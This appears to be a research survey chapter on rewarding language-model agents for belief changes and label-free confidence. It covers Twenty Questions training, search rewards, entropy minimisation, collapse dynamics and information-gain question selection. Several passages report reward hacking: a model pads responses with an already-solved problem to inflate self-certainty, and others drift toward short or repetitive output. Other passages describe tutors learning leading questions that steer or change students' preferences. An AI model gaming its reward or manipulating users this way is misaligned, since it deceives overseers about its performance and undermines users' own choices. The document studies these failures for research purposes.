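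## Other language-model agents rewarded for changes in belief

CURIO's entropy rewards don't use the user's true preference. Other groups also rewarded agents for changes in belief in 2026, but most of their rewards used the correct answer, including some whose descriptions suggest otherwise. Their results are better evidence for grounded rewards than for entropy rewards. They also help show how closely a language model's beliefs follow Bayes' rule, which the case for entropy rewards depends on.

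### Twenty Questions with a known answer

In Twenty Questions, one player picks a secret word and the other tries to find it by asking yes-or-no questions. Auzina, Strüber and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction*, trained language models as the questioner with a method they call ΔBelief-RL. After each answer, they use a short prompt to read off the probability $b_t$ that the questioner gives to the secret word. The reward for the turn then includes

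$$\lambda \max\left(0,\; \ln \frac{b_t}{b_{t-1}}\right)$$

where $\lambda$ is a weight. Each turn also gets the final result of the game, minus penalties for bad formatting, repeated questions and long games. The belief term is the log-accuracy reward without the discount and with all losses set to zero. Growing more confident in some other word earns nothing. Unlike in CURIO, the belief comes from the model in training, so training can change how it reads the answers as well as what it asks.

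The questioners were Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, and a larger Qwen3 model gave the answers. Both questioners first learned from 8,918 example turns written by Gemini 2.0 Flash. Reinforcement learning used 1,000 secret words, and the test used 433 others. The comparison method, StarPO, rewards only the outcome and gives every turn in a game the same credit.

| Training | Success, 1.7B | Success, 4B |
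|---|---|---|
| Examples only | 10.0% | 13.3% |
| With outcome reward | 16.5% | 24.4% |
| With outcome and belief reward | 24.8% | 33.7% |

DeepSeek-V3.2, a far larger model without this training, solved 14.4%. The belief reward's advantage of 8 to 9 points is much larger than the spread of about 1 point between repeated attempts, but that spread doesn't include differences between training runs. When other models gave the answers, the 4B questioner solved 31% to 38%.

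It's less clear that the reward worked by helping the models learn about the word faster. After this training, the probability of the secret word rose faster during a game in the 4B model. In the 1.7B model it rose no faster than before, yet the success rate improved nearly as much. The smaller model's extra wins must have come from something else, such as asking fewer repeated questions.

Auzina and colleagues set losses to zero for a practical reason. When they kept the negative values, training went noticeably worse, because large penalties could swamp the result of the game. But without those penalties, certainty about the wrong answer costs nothing, and a belief that swings away from the truth earns a reward each time it swings back. The tutor's choice between two neutral and two leading questions shows how much protection is left:

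| Average reward for two questions (nats) | Neutral | Leading |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| Log-accuracy | 0.51 | −1.34 |
| Log-accuracy with losses set to zero | 0.75 | 0.40 |

Neutral questions still rank first in the last row, but their advantage shrinks from 1.85 nats to 0.35. A developer who wants stable training can drop the penalties and keep the right ranking here, but the smaller advantage leaves less room for other errors. Training collapsed when the weight $\lambda$ was 0.5 or higher, and the best value was 0.1.

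The trained questioners also improved on tasks they weren't trained on. In one, the model questions a simulated user about their background and preferences before giving a final response. A judge scores the response from 1 to 10, and the ΔBelief-RL models scored up to 15% higher than models trained by existing methods. In a customer service task, they outscored StarPO by 5 points for the small model and 11 for the larger one.

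This suggests another way to handle missing labels. A developer can train an agent to ask good questions in games with known answers, then let it talk to users whose preferences nobody knows. Leading questions wouldn't have helped the agent find the secret word, so it had no reason to learn them. The evidence is still limited, because the users were simulated and the comparison included no agent trained on entropy. The researchers also acknowledge that the game has a single right answer, whereas a user may be happy with several different lessons.

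### A search reward described as a fall in entropy

*Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic Semantic Information Gain Reward* (Hu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) presents InfoReasoner, a system trained to answer factual questions by searching a collection of documents. The hidden variable is the answer, and the belief is a distribution over possible answers.

Such a belief is awkward to compute from free text, because "Einstein" and "He is Albert Einstein" are the same answer in different words. The researchers sample 12 answers from the model without any documents and 12 more with the retrieved documents. Within each set, a separate model checks every pair of answers, and two answers belong to the same cluster if each implies the other, given the question. The probability of a cluster is the sum of the probabilities of its answers. A search that makes the model's answers agree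 more reduces the entropy over clusters, and the researchers call this reduction semantic information gain.

The abstract presents information gain as something computed from the model's own outputs, and the theory defines it as a fall in entropy. But the reward used in training is

$$\ln p(c^* \mid \text{question and documents}) - \ln p(c^* \mid \text{question})$$

where $c^*$ is the cluster that contains the correct answer. This is a log-accuracy reward. The total reward also gives a point when the final answer exactly matches the correct one, so the truth enters twice. What the method avoids is having people label which searches were useful.

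In one of the paper's examples, the question is whether *Instinct* and *Popular Mechanics* are both magazines, and the correct answer is yes. The search finds a song called "Instinct", and the model answers no. The search gets a reward of −0.915, which means that the probability of the correct answer fell to 40% of its earlier value. Hu and colleagues interpret this as a rise in uncertainty, but the formula doesn't measure uncertainty. If "yes" went from 0.5 to 0.2 and "no" from 0.5 to 0.8, the model would have become more certain. Its entropy would have fallen from 0.69 to 0.50 nats, and a reward for reducing entropy would have given the misleading search +0.19.

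The grounded reward can also credit a good search when the final answer is wrong. When asked who plays the hitman in *The Hitman's Bodyguard*, the model found documents naming Samuel L. Jackson but still answered incorrectly. The search received a reward of +0.808, while a reward based only on the final answer would have been zero.

With a weight of zero on this reward, the three-billion-parameter model averaged 29.9% correct across seven question-answering benchmarks. With positive weights, it averaged 32.7% (0.2), 31.5% (0.4), 34.6% (0.6), 30.4% (0.8) and 32.0% (1.0). The scores rise and fall with no clear pattern, which suggests that chance moves them by a point or two. Every positive weight beat zero, but by only 2.3 points on average. Because the same benchmarks were used to compare the weights and to report the final result, the 4.7-point gain at a weight of 0.6 is probably an overestimate.

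The paper's theory also doesn't fully match its reward formula. The paper proves that rewards for successive falls in entropy add up to the total fall, as they do for the tutor. The formula instead compares every search with the same starting point, the model's answers without documents, and averages over the searches. The intermediate terms therefore don't cancel, but because of the averaging, an agent can't get a higher reward simply by searching more often.

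### When asking and updating hold each other back

To learn about a user, an agent must ask useful questions and update its beliefs based on the answers. In *On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents*, Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that weakness in either skill can stop the other from improving, which they call *information self-locking*. If an agent ignores the answers, a good question gets no more reward than a bad one, so training doesn't favor good questions. If the agent asks bad questions, it gets no useful answers with which to practice updating its beliefs.

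The experiments measure two skills separately, asking informative questions and updating estimates from the answers. In one task, the agent estimates how much a user cares about each of several attributes by asking the user to compare pairs of items. A question counts as informative if each item is better on at least one of the attributes asked about, since otherwise the answer is obvious in advance. In a medical task, questions are scored by how many new facts they get from a simulated patient. Updating counts as good if the agent's estimate moves towards the truth.

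When the agent was rewarded only for the outcome, its reward rose during training, but its questions got no better and sometimes got worse. The researchers then used a stronger method to update beliefs from the same questions and answers. With this method, the quality of the questions was much more closely related to the final reward. So the answers contained useful information that the agent's own updating had been wasting.

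They also replaced every reply from the patient with "Unknown". This lowered the agent's score from 41.25 to 30.5 before reinforcement learning, and from 61 to 55.5 afterwards. The trained agent scored higher while depending only about half as much on what the patient said. A measure of how firmly it stuck to its first judgment rose from 78.7 to 92.8.

The theory describes why such an agent stays stuck. Let $I$ be how much an ideal Bayesian would learn from the agent's questions, and $C$ how much the agent's own belief in the truth rises when it gets the answers. Under the theorem's assumptions, when both are small, one training step of size $\eta$ improves them by at most about

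$$\Delta I \le \eta\, \alpha\, C, \qquad \Delta C \le \eta\, (\beta_I I + \beta_C C)$$

where $\alpha$, $\beta_I$ and $\beta_C$ are constants of the task. An agent that learns almost nothing from answers has a $C$ near zero, so its questions hardly improve however informative they could become.

CURIO avoids part of this problem because its user model is a separate model that can use good answers from the start. If developers computed entropy from the agent's own belief instead, self-locking could earn a high reward. With two user types, an agent that becomes 99% certain after the user's opening message and never updates that belief has earned 0.64 of the 0.69 nats available.

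The proposed remedy, AREW, adds a rough judgment of each step. A question gets +1 if the reply reveals something useful and −1 if it doesn't. During training, the algorithm moves credit from the −1 steps to the +1 steps of the same conversation, so the adjustments add up to zero and the outcome reward stays the same. A second version also judges the agent's belief updates, giving +1 when its stated confidence in the true answer rises and −1 when it falls. Only these update judgments require labels, because the reply is enough to judge a question.

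The results below are for Qwen2.5-7B on three of the seven tasks.

| Task | Outcome reward only | Questions judged | Questions and updates judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences, three attributes per question | 18.3 | 32.0 | 80.3 |
| Medical diagnosis | 50.5 | 57.3 | 61.3 |
| Troubleshooting, hard version | 21.3 | 36.0 | 42.3 |

The average score across all seven tasks and two base models rises from 30.9 to 49.0 when only the questions are judged, and to 55.6 when the updates are judged too. Nearly three quarters of the gain therefore came from judging the questions, which needs no labels beyond the outcome reward, though this comparison is rough because the scores don't all use the same scale.

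The jump to 80.3 is less reliable evidence than the average across tasks. To test robustness, Zou and colleagues reversed some of the judgments at random. Reversing 10% lowered the score on that task to 40.0, while reversing 20% gave 65.0. More noise should not help, so single results here can probably vary by tens of points. Reversing half of the judgments makes them random, yet the score was still 30.3, well above the 18.3 without AREW.

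Judging a question by its reply also wouldn't protect the tutor's students from leading questions. When a student who likes stories politely agrees to build something, the reply looks like new information, so the question would get +1.

### Responses that depend on who is asking

*Maximizing mutual information between user-contexts and responses improves LLM personalization* (Nam, Li and Jaques, 2026) presents MIPO, a method that needs a description of the user but no correct answers and nobody to rate the responses. For each prompt, the model writes one response with this description and usually one without it. Training then makes the model prefer the first response to the second.

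This approximately maximizes a reward of $\ln \pi(y \mid x, c) - \ln \pi(y \mid x)$, where $\pi$ is the model before training, $x$ is the prompt, $c$ is the description and $y$ is the response. The reward is high for responses that are likely for this user but unlikely in general. Its average over responses from $\pi$ is the *mutual information* between response and description, given the prompt:

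$$I(Y; C \mid X) = H(C \mid X) - H(C \mid X, Y)$$

The right-hand side is also a fall in entropy. It measures how much someone could learn about the user from the assistant's response alone. The entropy reward instead depends on how much more certain the user model becomes during the conversation, whether or not the tutor treats different students differently.

A tutor that gives everyone hands-on lessons can earn an entropy reward of 0.64 nats per student by making the user model 99% certain, but the mutual information between student type and lesson is zero because every student gets the same lessons. Mutual information reaches its maximum of 0.69 nats if the tutor always gives students their preferred style. It also reaches that maximum if the tutor always gives them the other style, since an observer could still work out the student's type from the lesson. Mutual information by itself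 requires only that responses differ between users. In MIPO, they differ in the right direction because the model already has some idea of how to follow a description.

Nam and colleagues tested five models on three datasets, two of them from real users. They compared MIPO with giving the model the description and telling it to personalize. MIPO had the higher win rate in all 15 comparisons, by 0.5 to 35 percentage points. On one of the real-user datasets, for example, Qwen2.5-1.5B's win rate against the responses users had chosen rose from 63.5% to 78.8%. The largest model, with seven billion parameters, improved much less. The judges were larger models that scored how well a response fitted the stated preferences, and ties counted as wins.

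When reinforcement learning maximized the mutual information more directly, using the model being trained to compute the reward, the same Qwen model's win rate fell to 39.7%. MIPO computes the reward with the original model, which gives training less opportunity to distort it.

For the two real-user datasets, GPT-4o wrote the user descriptions from responses that each user had chosen and rejected. MIPO therefore starts with the kind of knowledge that the tutor is trying to gain. A developer could combine the two by asking questions to learn about the user and then using MIPO to tailor responses to the answers, but a wrong belief about the user would then lead to responses that fit that belief instead of the user.

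### Whether these beliefs follow Bayes' rule

The case for the entropy reward depends on the agent having a calibrated belief, which exact Bayesian updating would provide. The self-locking experiments are evidence that language models can fall well short of this. A stronger updating method extracted more information from the same answers, which would have been impossible if the agent had updated exactly. Hu and colleagues also acknowledge that language models aren't perfect Bayesian updaters, and that a model may keep its pre-search belief despite new evidence.

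Auzina and colleagues got a more encouraging result when they gave Qwen3 models records of Twenty Questions games played by DeepSeek-V3.2. The probability that the models assigned to the secret word rose as the games went on, and rose more in successful games. The models were clearly using some of the evidence. But this doesn't establish calibration, because the probability of the right word would also rise in a model that was becoming overconfident. Tracking the probabilities of plausible wrong words in the same games would help. If those also rose on average, the models might just be assigning higher probability to any plausible word late in a game.

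A developer can test a user model without labels by using the martingale property, which is that an exact belief stays the same on average after the next reply. The developer collects every moment when the user model gives "hands-on" a probability of 0.9, then averages the probabilities it gives "hands-on" one turn later. If the average isn't close to 0.9, the user model's beliefs aren't exact.

Take the user model from the example of leading questions, which assumes that answers are 90% reliable and moves from 0.5 to 0.9 after one "yes". What happens next depends on how the students really answer:

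| What is really happening | Average belief one turn later | Students at 0.9 who are hands-on |
|---|---|---|
| The assumption is correct | 0.90 | 90% |
| Only 70% of each type answer as expected | 0.78 | 70% |
| The tutor asks leading questions | 0.97 | 51% |
| Students answer the opposite of what the model expects | 0.90 | 10% |
| The belief depends on message length and then stays fixed | 0.90 | 50% |

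The test detects the problems in the second and third rows. For the second, 100 conversations give a standard error of about 0.024, so a fall of 0.12 is nearly five standard errors. Checking the true types of 100 students would detect the same problem about as reliably, but would require 100 labels.

The test misses the last two rows completely. If half of all students write long messages, a user model that treats message length as a sign of learning style can move its probability from 0.5 to 0.9 for one half of the students and to 0.1 for the other. The average stays at 0.5, as it should, and the tutor receives a reward of 0.37 nats per student without learning anything. An agent that commits early and then ignores all replies also passes the test at every later turn.

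A test can fail for reasons other than faulty updating. The starting probabilities might not match the mix of students, or the tutor might be persuading students to change their preference, which would also move the average.

A user model that fails the test shouldn't supply an entropy reward until someone finds out why, and one that passes should still be checked against a few labels. Suppose a developer checks 20 students whose type the model predicted with a stated probability of 0.9, and requires at least 15 of the predictions to be correct. A calibrated model passes this label check 99% of the time, and one that relies on message length passes 2% of the time.

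The developer also has to repeat both checks as training changes the tutor's questions. Repeating the martingale test takes little extra work, since training already produces the conversations and the beliefs. The developer can therefore run it on every new version of the tutor and run the labelled check less often.

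## Training experiments that reward confidence in an answer without labels

To check whether a tutor's growing certainty is justified, a developer needs students whose preferences are already known. This kind of check is easier in mathematics, where researchers can give a language model problems with known answers, hide the answers during training, and use them afterwards to see whether the model improved. The hidden variable is the correct answer, and the belief is the spread of answers the model gives over many attempts at the same problem. A confidence reward rises when this spread narrows, even if it narrows around a wrong answer.

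In 2025, several groups trained models by rewarding confidence in an answer without using labels, and accuracy often rose almost as much as it did with labels. In longer experiments in 2026, the gains usually reversed.

### Three ways to score confidence

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Before each token, it computes a probability for everything in its vocabulary, which has about 150,000 entries in Qwen2.5, an open model from Alibaba. Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, reward a response of $T$ tokens with minus the average entropy of these distributions:

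$$r = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} H(p_t)$$

*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning* (Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses the sum instead of the average. Either way, the reward depends on the model's certainty about its wording as well as its answer. A model that is sure the answer is 12 but could start its next sentence with "so" or "therefore" still has high entropy at that word.

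*Right Question is Already Half the Answer* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduces EMPO, which has a model write several responses to a problem and clusters them by final answer, regardless of wording. The reward for each response is its cluster's share of all the responses. If six of ten responses end in 12, three in 15 and one in 20, the rewards are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 respectively. Training makes the most common answer more frequent, so the entropy over clusters falls from 0.90 nats towards zero. Majority voting is a simpler version that gives a reward of 1 to the most common answer and 0 to all others. InfoReasoner, the search system described earlier, also clusters answers but rewards the cluster that contains the correct one.

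The third reward is *self-certainty*, which Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025) use in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* for a method called Intuitor. It is the average divergence between a uniform distribution $U$ over the vocabulary and the model's own distribution:

$$r = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} D_{\text{KL}}(U \,\Vert\, p_t)$$

Because $U$ gives every token the same weight, this reward depends heavily on how little probability the model gives to unlikely tokens. With a vocabulary of four tokens, probabilities of 0.91, 0.03, 0.03 and 0.03 have an entropy of 0.40 nats and a self-certainty of 1.27. Probabilities of 0.495, 0.495, 0.005 and 0.005 have both higher entropy (0.75 nats) and higher self-certainty (1.61). A model can therefore score well on self-certainty while giving two possible next tokens equal probability.

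### Gains close to those from labelled training

The table compares each reward with ordinary reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers. Agarwal and colleagues tested token entropy by training on 35,000 maths problems. Zhang and colleagues tested clusters with 20,000 problems, and Zhao and colleagues tested self-certainty with 7,500. For MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test across many subjects, Zhang and colleagues used 18,000 general questions.

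| Reward | Starting model | Test | Before | With labels | Confidence only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Five maths benchmarks | 24.9% | 43.9% | 42.9% |
| Clusters | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Five maths benchmarks | 30.7% | 46.8% | 48.1% |
| Clusters | Qwen2.5-7B | MMLU-Pro | 32.1% | 54.5% | 50.1% |
| Self-certainty | Qwen2.5-3B | MATH500 | 54.4% | 63.6% | 61.2% |
| Token entropy | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Five maths benchmarks | 19.6% | 25.6% | 19.9% |

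Qwen2.5-Math-7B did slightly better with clusters than with labels, but some of the gains in the table reflect low starting scores. When Zhang and colleagues put five worked examples in the prompt, the untrained Qwen2.5-7B scored 46.8% on MMLU-Pro, 14.7 points higher than without them. Training had raised the score by 18 points. Baselines also depend on the testing method. The untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 43.8% on competition problems from the MATH collection in Agarwal and colleagues' tests and 64.8% in Zhang and colleagues'. The conference version of *Right Question is Already Half the Answer* reports an average of 33.7% before training and 51.6% after.

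The most extreme case is a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that Zhao and colleagues trained on self-certainty. Its score on grade-school word problems rose from 0.2% to 71.1%, mainly because it had produced repetitive gibberish before training. But better formatting doesn't obviously explain the 3B model's gain on a programming test. Training it on maths with self-certainty as the reward raised its score from 9.3% to 15.3%, while rewarding correct maths answers left it at 8.5%. Zhao and colleagues found that models trained on self-certainty often reasoned in plain language before writing code.

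Agarwal and colleagues stopped training early based on results on a validation set. If they scored those results against correct answers, as is usual, their method also used labels to decide when to stop.

### Gains from random rewards

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao et al., 2025) suggested that even random rewards could improve a model's reasoning. If so, a gain under an entropy reward doesn't by itself show that confidence was a useful signal. Prabhudesai and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by giving each response a random reward of 0 or 1. They also trained a version only to put its answer in the required format.

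| Reward | Average over five benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Before training | 50.2% |
| Correct format | 52.8% |
| Random | 52.8% |
| Self-certainty | 55.5% |
| Majority vote | 55.9% |
| Token entropy | 57.7% |

Random rewards produced about a third of the gain that the token entropy reward did, and no more than the format reward did. A plausible reading is that almost any training on these problems teaches the model to present its answers properly, and that rewarding confidence improves results further. Across six models and five benchmarks, the token entropy reward beat the format reward in 25 of 30 comparisons.

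The evidence for ranking the three confidence rewards is weaker. Token entropy leads because of AIME, a set of only 30 competition problems. Without AIME, token entropy averages 65.4% and majority voting 65.6%. On every benchmark except the grade-school problems, the researchers trained on the test questions, without the answers, so those scores measure adaptation to a known set of questions.

Other results make early gains on Qwen models hard to interpret. Wang's *Entropy Maximization Alone Can Improve LLM Reasoning Performance* discusses an experiment in which rewarding *higher* entropy, with no reward for correct answers, improved a small Qwen maths model by 27.4% on MATH500. If a reward and its opposite both help at first, the early gain can't be due only to greater confidence. Random rewards aren't reliably helpful. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, random rewards and entropy minimization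 both led to collapse, while rewarding self-certainty led to steady improvement.

A model may also have seen the test problems before, in which case training may only bring out memorized answers. *One-shot Entropy Minimization for Language Model Reasoning* tested a seven-billion-parameter model trained from scratch on data that excluded such problems. About ten training steps on a single unlabelled example still improved its mathematics, logic and coding. Memorized test answers therefore can't explain all the gains, but learning to present answers better could explain some.

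The CURIO exercise experiment had no random-reward control. Its advisors improved by 15.5 points when rewarded with the entropy difference, but without a comparison to a random bonus of the same size, we can't tell how much of that improvement came from the information in the reward.

### Sharpening, with numbers

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, argue that all confidence rewards ultimately *sharpen* the model's initial distribution, making its most likely answers even more likely. For majority voting, they calculate that if a round of training ran to completion, it would multiply the odds of the most common answer by $e^{1/\beta}$, where $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty for changing the model.

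With $\beta = 1$, the odds grow by a factor of 2.72 per round. The table follows two problems. The model gets the first right 60% of the time. It gets the second right 40% of the time and gives the same wrong answer the other 60%.

| Completed rounds | Right answer starts at 60% | Right answer starts at 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 40% |
| 1 | 80% | 20% |
| 2 | 92% | 8% |
| 3 | 97% | 3% |
| 5 | 99.6% | 0.4% |

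Each round of actual training moves the model only part of the way towards always giving the answer it initially gave most often. He and colleagues prove that training still ends there, as long as that answer stays the most common and each step makes it more common. A model that is right 40% of the time can end up always right if its wrong answers are split among six alternatives at 10% each.

The reward is the same for both problems in the table, because entropy has fallen by 0.62 nats on each by the time the favourite answer reaches 99%. The log-accuracy reward would be +0.50 on the first problem and −3.69 on the second.

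Across a set of problems, accuracy after training depends on how often the model's most common answer is correct. Suppose 70 of 100 problems are like the first and 30 like the second. Average accuracy rises from 54% to 70%, although the model has learned no new mathematics. If only 40 are like the first, accuracy falls from 48% to 40%. In this simple account, a developer could get the same final accuracy without training by sampling many answers and taking the most common one. The trained model needs less compute to answer because one sample is enough.

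Sharpening also removes correct answers that the model used to find occasionally. On the second problem, the original model has a 99% chance of being right at least once in ten tries. After five completed rounds, the chance is about 4%. Consistent with this, Zhang and colleagues found that their trained models did better than their original model with few attempts per problem, but with tens or hundreds of attempts the original caught up and sometimes did better. The same happened with training on correct answers, so this loss isn't unique to confidence rewards.

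He and colleagues also trained a small Qwen model separately on each of 25 problems, with an entropy reward. On 22 of them, the model only became more confident in its initial answer, right or wrong. Its answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one.

Training had less predictable effects on other problems. The researchers trained the model on six problems, one at a time, where the response with the highest reward was mostly wrong. Two problems outside the training set still went from wrong to right. These were the only two that had changed to right when the model trained on them directly, so they were already known to benefit from sharpening. Sharpening can therefore spread between problems, but this result is poor evidence that training on errors generally helps.

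### When the gains peak and what collapse looks like

Much of the improvement can come very early. After ten training steps, Zhao and colleagues' 3B model scored 81.1% on grade-school problems and 61.8% on MATH500, but by the end of training it had fallen to 79.2% and 61.2%. The model trained on correct answers was slower at first but kept improving. Over the same period, it rose from 75.8% to 82.6% on the grade-school problems and from 59.6% to 63.6% on MATH500.

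He and colleagues trained for longer, on about 17,000 problems. Training with a majority-vote reward initially matched or beat training with labels on three competition benchmarks, but accuracy then fell while the reward kept rising. They tried five confidence rewards and varied four training settings, and nearly every combination eventually got worse. The most stable one lasted about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the problems.

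The form of the collapse depends on the reward:

- **Very short answers.** One reward multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens in a response. At 0.9 per token, ten tokens score 0.35 and a hundred score 0.00003, so the model learns to write almost nothing.
- **Repetition.** Average token entropy falls when the model adds predictable text. If a 100-token response averages 0.5 nats, another 100 tokens of repetition at 0.05 nats bring the average down to 0.275. Agarwal and colleagues' sum would instead go up with every added token, which favours short responses.
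- **Slow decline.** Self-certainty and majority voting lasted longest. Neither collapsed within one pass through the data, though both got worse later.

Researchers cannot detect any of this from a rising reward. Confidence and accuracy can rise together even when a model becomes badly overconfident, for example if its confidence goes from 0.6 to 0.95 while its accuracy goes from 60% to 70%. Prabhudesai and colleagues take this correlation as a sign that their model was well calibrated overall, though they do warn that confident errors could make their method fail catastrophically.

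Zhang and colleagues try to prevent such failures by skipping problems where the entropy over clusters is very high (the answers are close to random) or very low (the answer is already settled). This filter can't remove the harmful problem in the sharpening table, because a 60/40 split has the same entropy whichever answer is correct.

The choice of model that computes the reward also matters. When Zhao and colleagues computed self-certainty with a frozen copy of the original model, the model in training learned to exploit the reward after about 100 steps. It added a second, already solved problem to its response, which raised the score while accuracy collapsed. Computing self-certainty with the current model prevented this in their runs. CURIO also computes its reward with a frozen model, in its case a user model.

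When He and colleagues trained models for 600 steps on sets of different sizes, those trained on 32 or 128 problems stayed stable, while those trained on 512 or more collapsed. Training stayed stable even on 32 problems chosen because the majority answer was usually wrong. The model became certain of wrong answers on those problems, yet improved on two competition benchmarks. The researchers think a small set changes the model only locally. After training on 32 problems, the model's KL divergence from the original was 0.057, about half as large as with 512. Small training sets may also help explain why Prabhudesai and colleagues, who often trained on 30 to 500 questions, saw gains where others saw collapse.

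### Which starting models benefit

Training a model to be more confident in its answers helps if it already tends to prefer correct ones. In the Llama row of the results table, training with labels added 6 points, while rewarding low token entropy added only 0.3. Llama could learn from the problems, but its confidence was a poor indicator of whether an answer was correct.

He et al. found that models differed greatly in how long they could train on majority-vote rewards before failing. Llama-3.1-8B failed by step 40, while a version further trained on example responses lasted longer. Qwen2.5-1.5B came close to failing by step 200. A related model, previously trained on a stronger reasoning model's responses, kept its reward accuracy above 80% throughout. Reward accuracy is the share of rewards that match those the true answers would give.

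They propose using how long a model trains before collapsing to choose models for ordinary reinforcement learning. Their *model collapse step* is the step at which reward accuracy falls below 1%. Across seven models, later collapse was associated with larger gains from training on labels, and the test used 5.6 times fewer tokens than full training. They describe the test as label-free, but their definition of reward accuracy requires the correct answers, so a developer without labels would need another sign of collapse.

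### What carries over to users

Agarwal and colleagues report the result closest to the tutor's task. They tested whether a model could predict a person's values by giving it statements known to be true of that person and asking whether the person would agree with a new one. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was right 65.9% of the time before training, and three forms of entropy minimization raised this to between 66.0% and 66.3%. The researchers suggest that the model's confidence reflects broad assumptions from its original training, which don't fit each individual. A user model with the same bias would improve little by becoming more confident in its initial guesses.

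A developer who tests a confidence reward only briefly could see an improvement and miss the later decline, which is another reason to repeat the labelled check throughout training. The step counts for these changes vary widely even between maths models, so they don't transfer to other settings.

Training can avoid relying on sharpening when an answer is easier to check than to find. He and colleagues used a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. A model trained on its own checks of its answers did much better than one trained on entropy. A tutor has no equally simple calculation for checking whether a student prefers stories, so it would have to rely on evidence from the student, such as a later choice or quiz result.

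Mathematics is also safer in that the model can't change which answer is right, even if it becomes certain of a wrong one. A tutor, however, may change what the student wants or show the controlling behaviour that Wan and colleagues saw. A confidence reward that worked perfectly on maths would therefore still need separate tests with users.

But a tutor can also gather new evidence by asking the student a question. A maths model gets no new evidence about a problem during training, though more reasoning may help it use what it already knows. Reasoning can't reveal a preference that the student hasn't expressed. Suppose a student prefers stories, but the tutor gives "hands-on" a probability of 0.6 and "stories" 0.4. Sharpening this belief would make the tutor certain of the wrong preference. If the tutor instead asks a neutral question that 90% of students answer in line with their preference,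 there is a 90% chance that the reply will raise the probability of "stories" to 0.86.

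## Tests of choosing questions by expected information gain

A tutor can find a good neutral question without training. It lists some candidate questions, uses a fixed user model to calculate how much entropy each one would remove on average, and asks the one with the highest average. After the reply, it updates its belief and repeats the process. No reward changes the tutor or the user model, so the tutor can't learn wordings that make the model's estimates wrong. Researchers have tested this method on robots and language models, sometimes with human participants, and most of the tests measured the belief's accuracy as well as its certainty.

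### How the rule scores a question

For a question $q$ with possible answers $a$, the expected information gain is

$$\text{EIG}(q) = H(b) - \sum_a P(a \mid q)\, H(b_{q,a}) = H(a \mid q) - \sum_u b(u)\, H(a \mid q, u)$$

where $b_{q,a}$ is the belief after hearing answer $a$. The first form is the expected fall in entropy, and the second is the one that gave the values of the exercise advisor's opening questions. The second is often easier to calculate, because a multiple-choice question has a handful of answers while the list of possible users may be enormous.

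The table applies it to a tutor whose belief is 0.5/0.5.

| Question | "Yes" from hands-on / story students | Entropy of the answer | Entropy if the type is known | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do you want to build something today? | 90% / 10% | 0.69 | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| Do you prefer chocolate to vanilla? | 50% / 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Do you want to understand this topic? | 99% / 99% | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0 |

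Expected information gain favours the first question because knowing the type makes its answer much easier to predict. A simpler rule, which picks the question with the most unpredictable answer, rates the first and second questions equally. If the tutor could also ask for the student's favourite among eight equally popular ice cream flavours, the simpler rule would choose that question, since its answer has an entropy of 2.08 nats. The same weakness could leave Orseau's early agent watching a detuned television. *BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) also uses ice cream to make this point, about a system that asks people about films. It adds that dropping the second term saves no computation, because both terms use the same predicted answers.

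Selecting questions this way is also safer than training on the entropy reward, because it relies on predicted answers instead of real ones. In the example of leading questions, the user model ignores the wording, so it predicts that two leading questions will remove 0.51 nats, the same as two neutral ones. A tutor in training learns from students' real replies that leading questions earn 0.59, but a tutor that only selects questions doesn't get this feedback, so it won't learn to prefer them. It can still favour questions whose value a misspecified user model overestimates, and if it happens to ask a leading question, its belief will be just as wrong.

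### Robots that ask people to compare movements

Some early tests with people come from robotics. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) describes a household robot that needs to learn how fast its owner wants it to reach for the plates. The robot demonstrates two movements and asks which is better. It models the owner's hidden preferences as a set of weights on features such as speed and distance from obstacles, and assumes that people choose between similar movements almost at random.

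The standard method at the time was *volume removal*, which Sadigh and colleagues had introduced for this task in 2017. It picks the question expected to rule out the largest share of the possible weights. With two options, A and B, the score works out to

$$1 - P(A)^2 - P(B)^2$$

which depends only on how unpredictable the choice is overall. Bıyık and colleagues proved that showing the same movement twice gets the highest possible score, 0.5, although the answer reveals nothing. The method had worked in practice because the search for the best question usually got stuck on some other question first.

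Two different movements can still be too similar to compare. If the owner's ideal speed could be anything from 0 to 10 metres per second, asking whether they prefer 4.9 or 5.1 splits the range in half, but hardly anyone could see the difference. Asking whether they prefer 2 or 8 splits it at the same point and is much easier to answer. Expected information gain is higher for the easier question because it subtracts the uncertainty about the answer that would remain even if the robot knew what its owner wanted.

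Bıyık and colleagues simulated four tasks, each with 100 randomly chosen sets of true weights, and measured how closely the learned weights matched the true ones. The match improved faster with expected information gain than with volume removal on all four tasks. They also recruited 15 people for two of the simulated tasks, driving a car and tossing an object into baskets, and 12 people for a task with a real robot arm. Each participant answered 15 questions from each method in random order, without knowing which method produced which question. People rated the information-gain questions as easier on all three tasks.

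The study also checked accuracy, but only for the driving and tossing tasks. Participants compared two movements, one based on the weights from each method, and on average preferred the one from information gain (p < 0.05 on both tasks). This is good evidence against volume removal, but the study had no group that answered random questions. In the simulations, information-gain questions drew only slightly fewer wrong answers than random ones, so participants may have found the information-gain questions easier partly because the volume-removal questions were hard.

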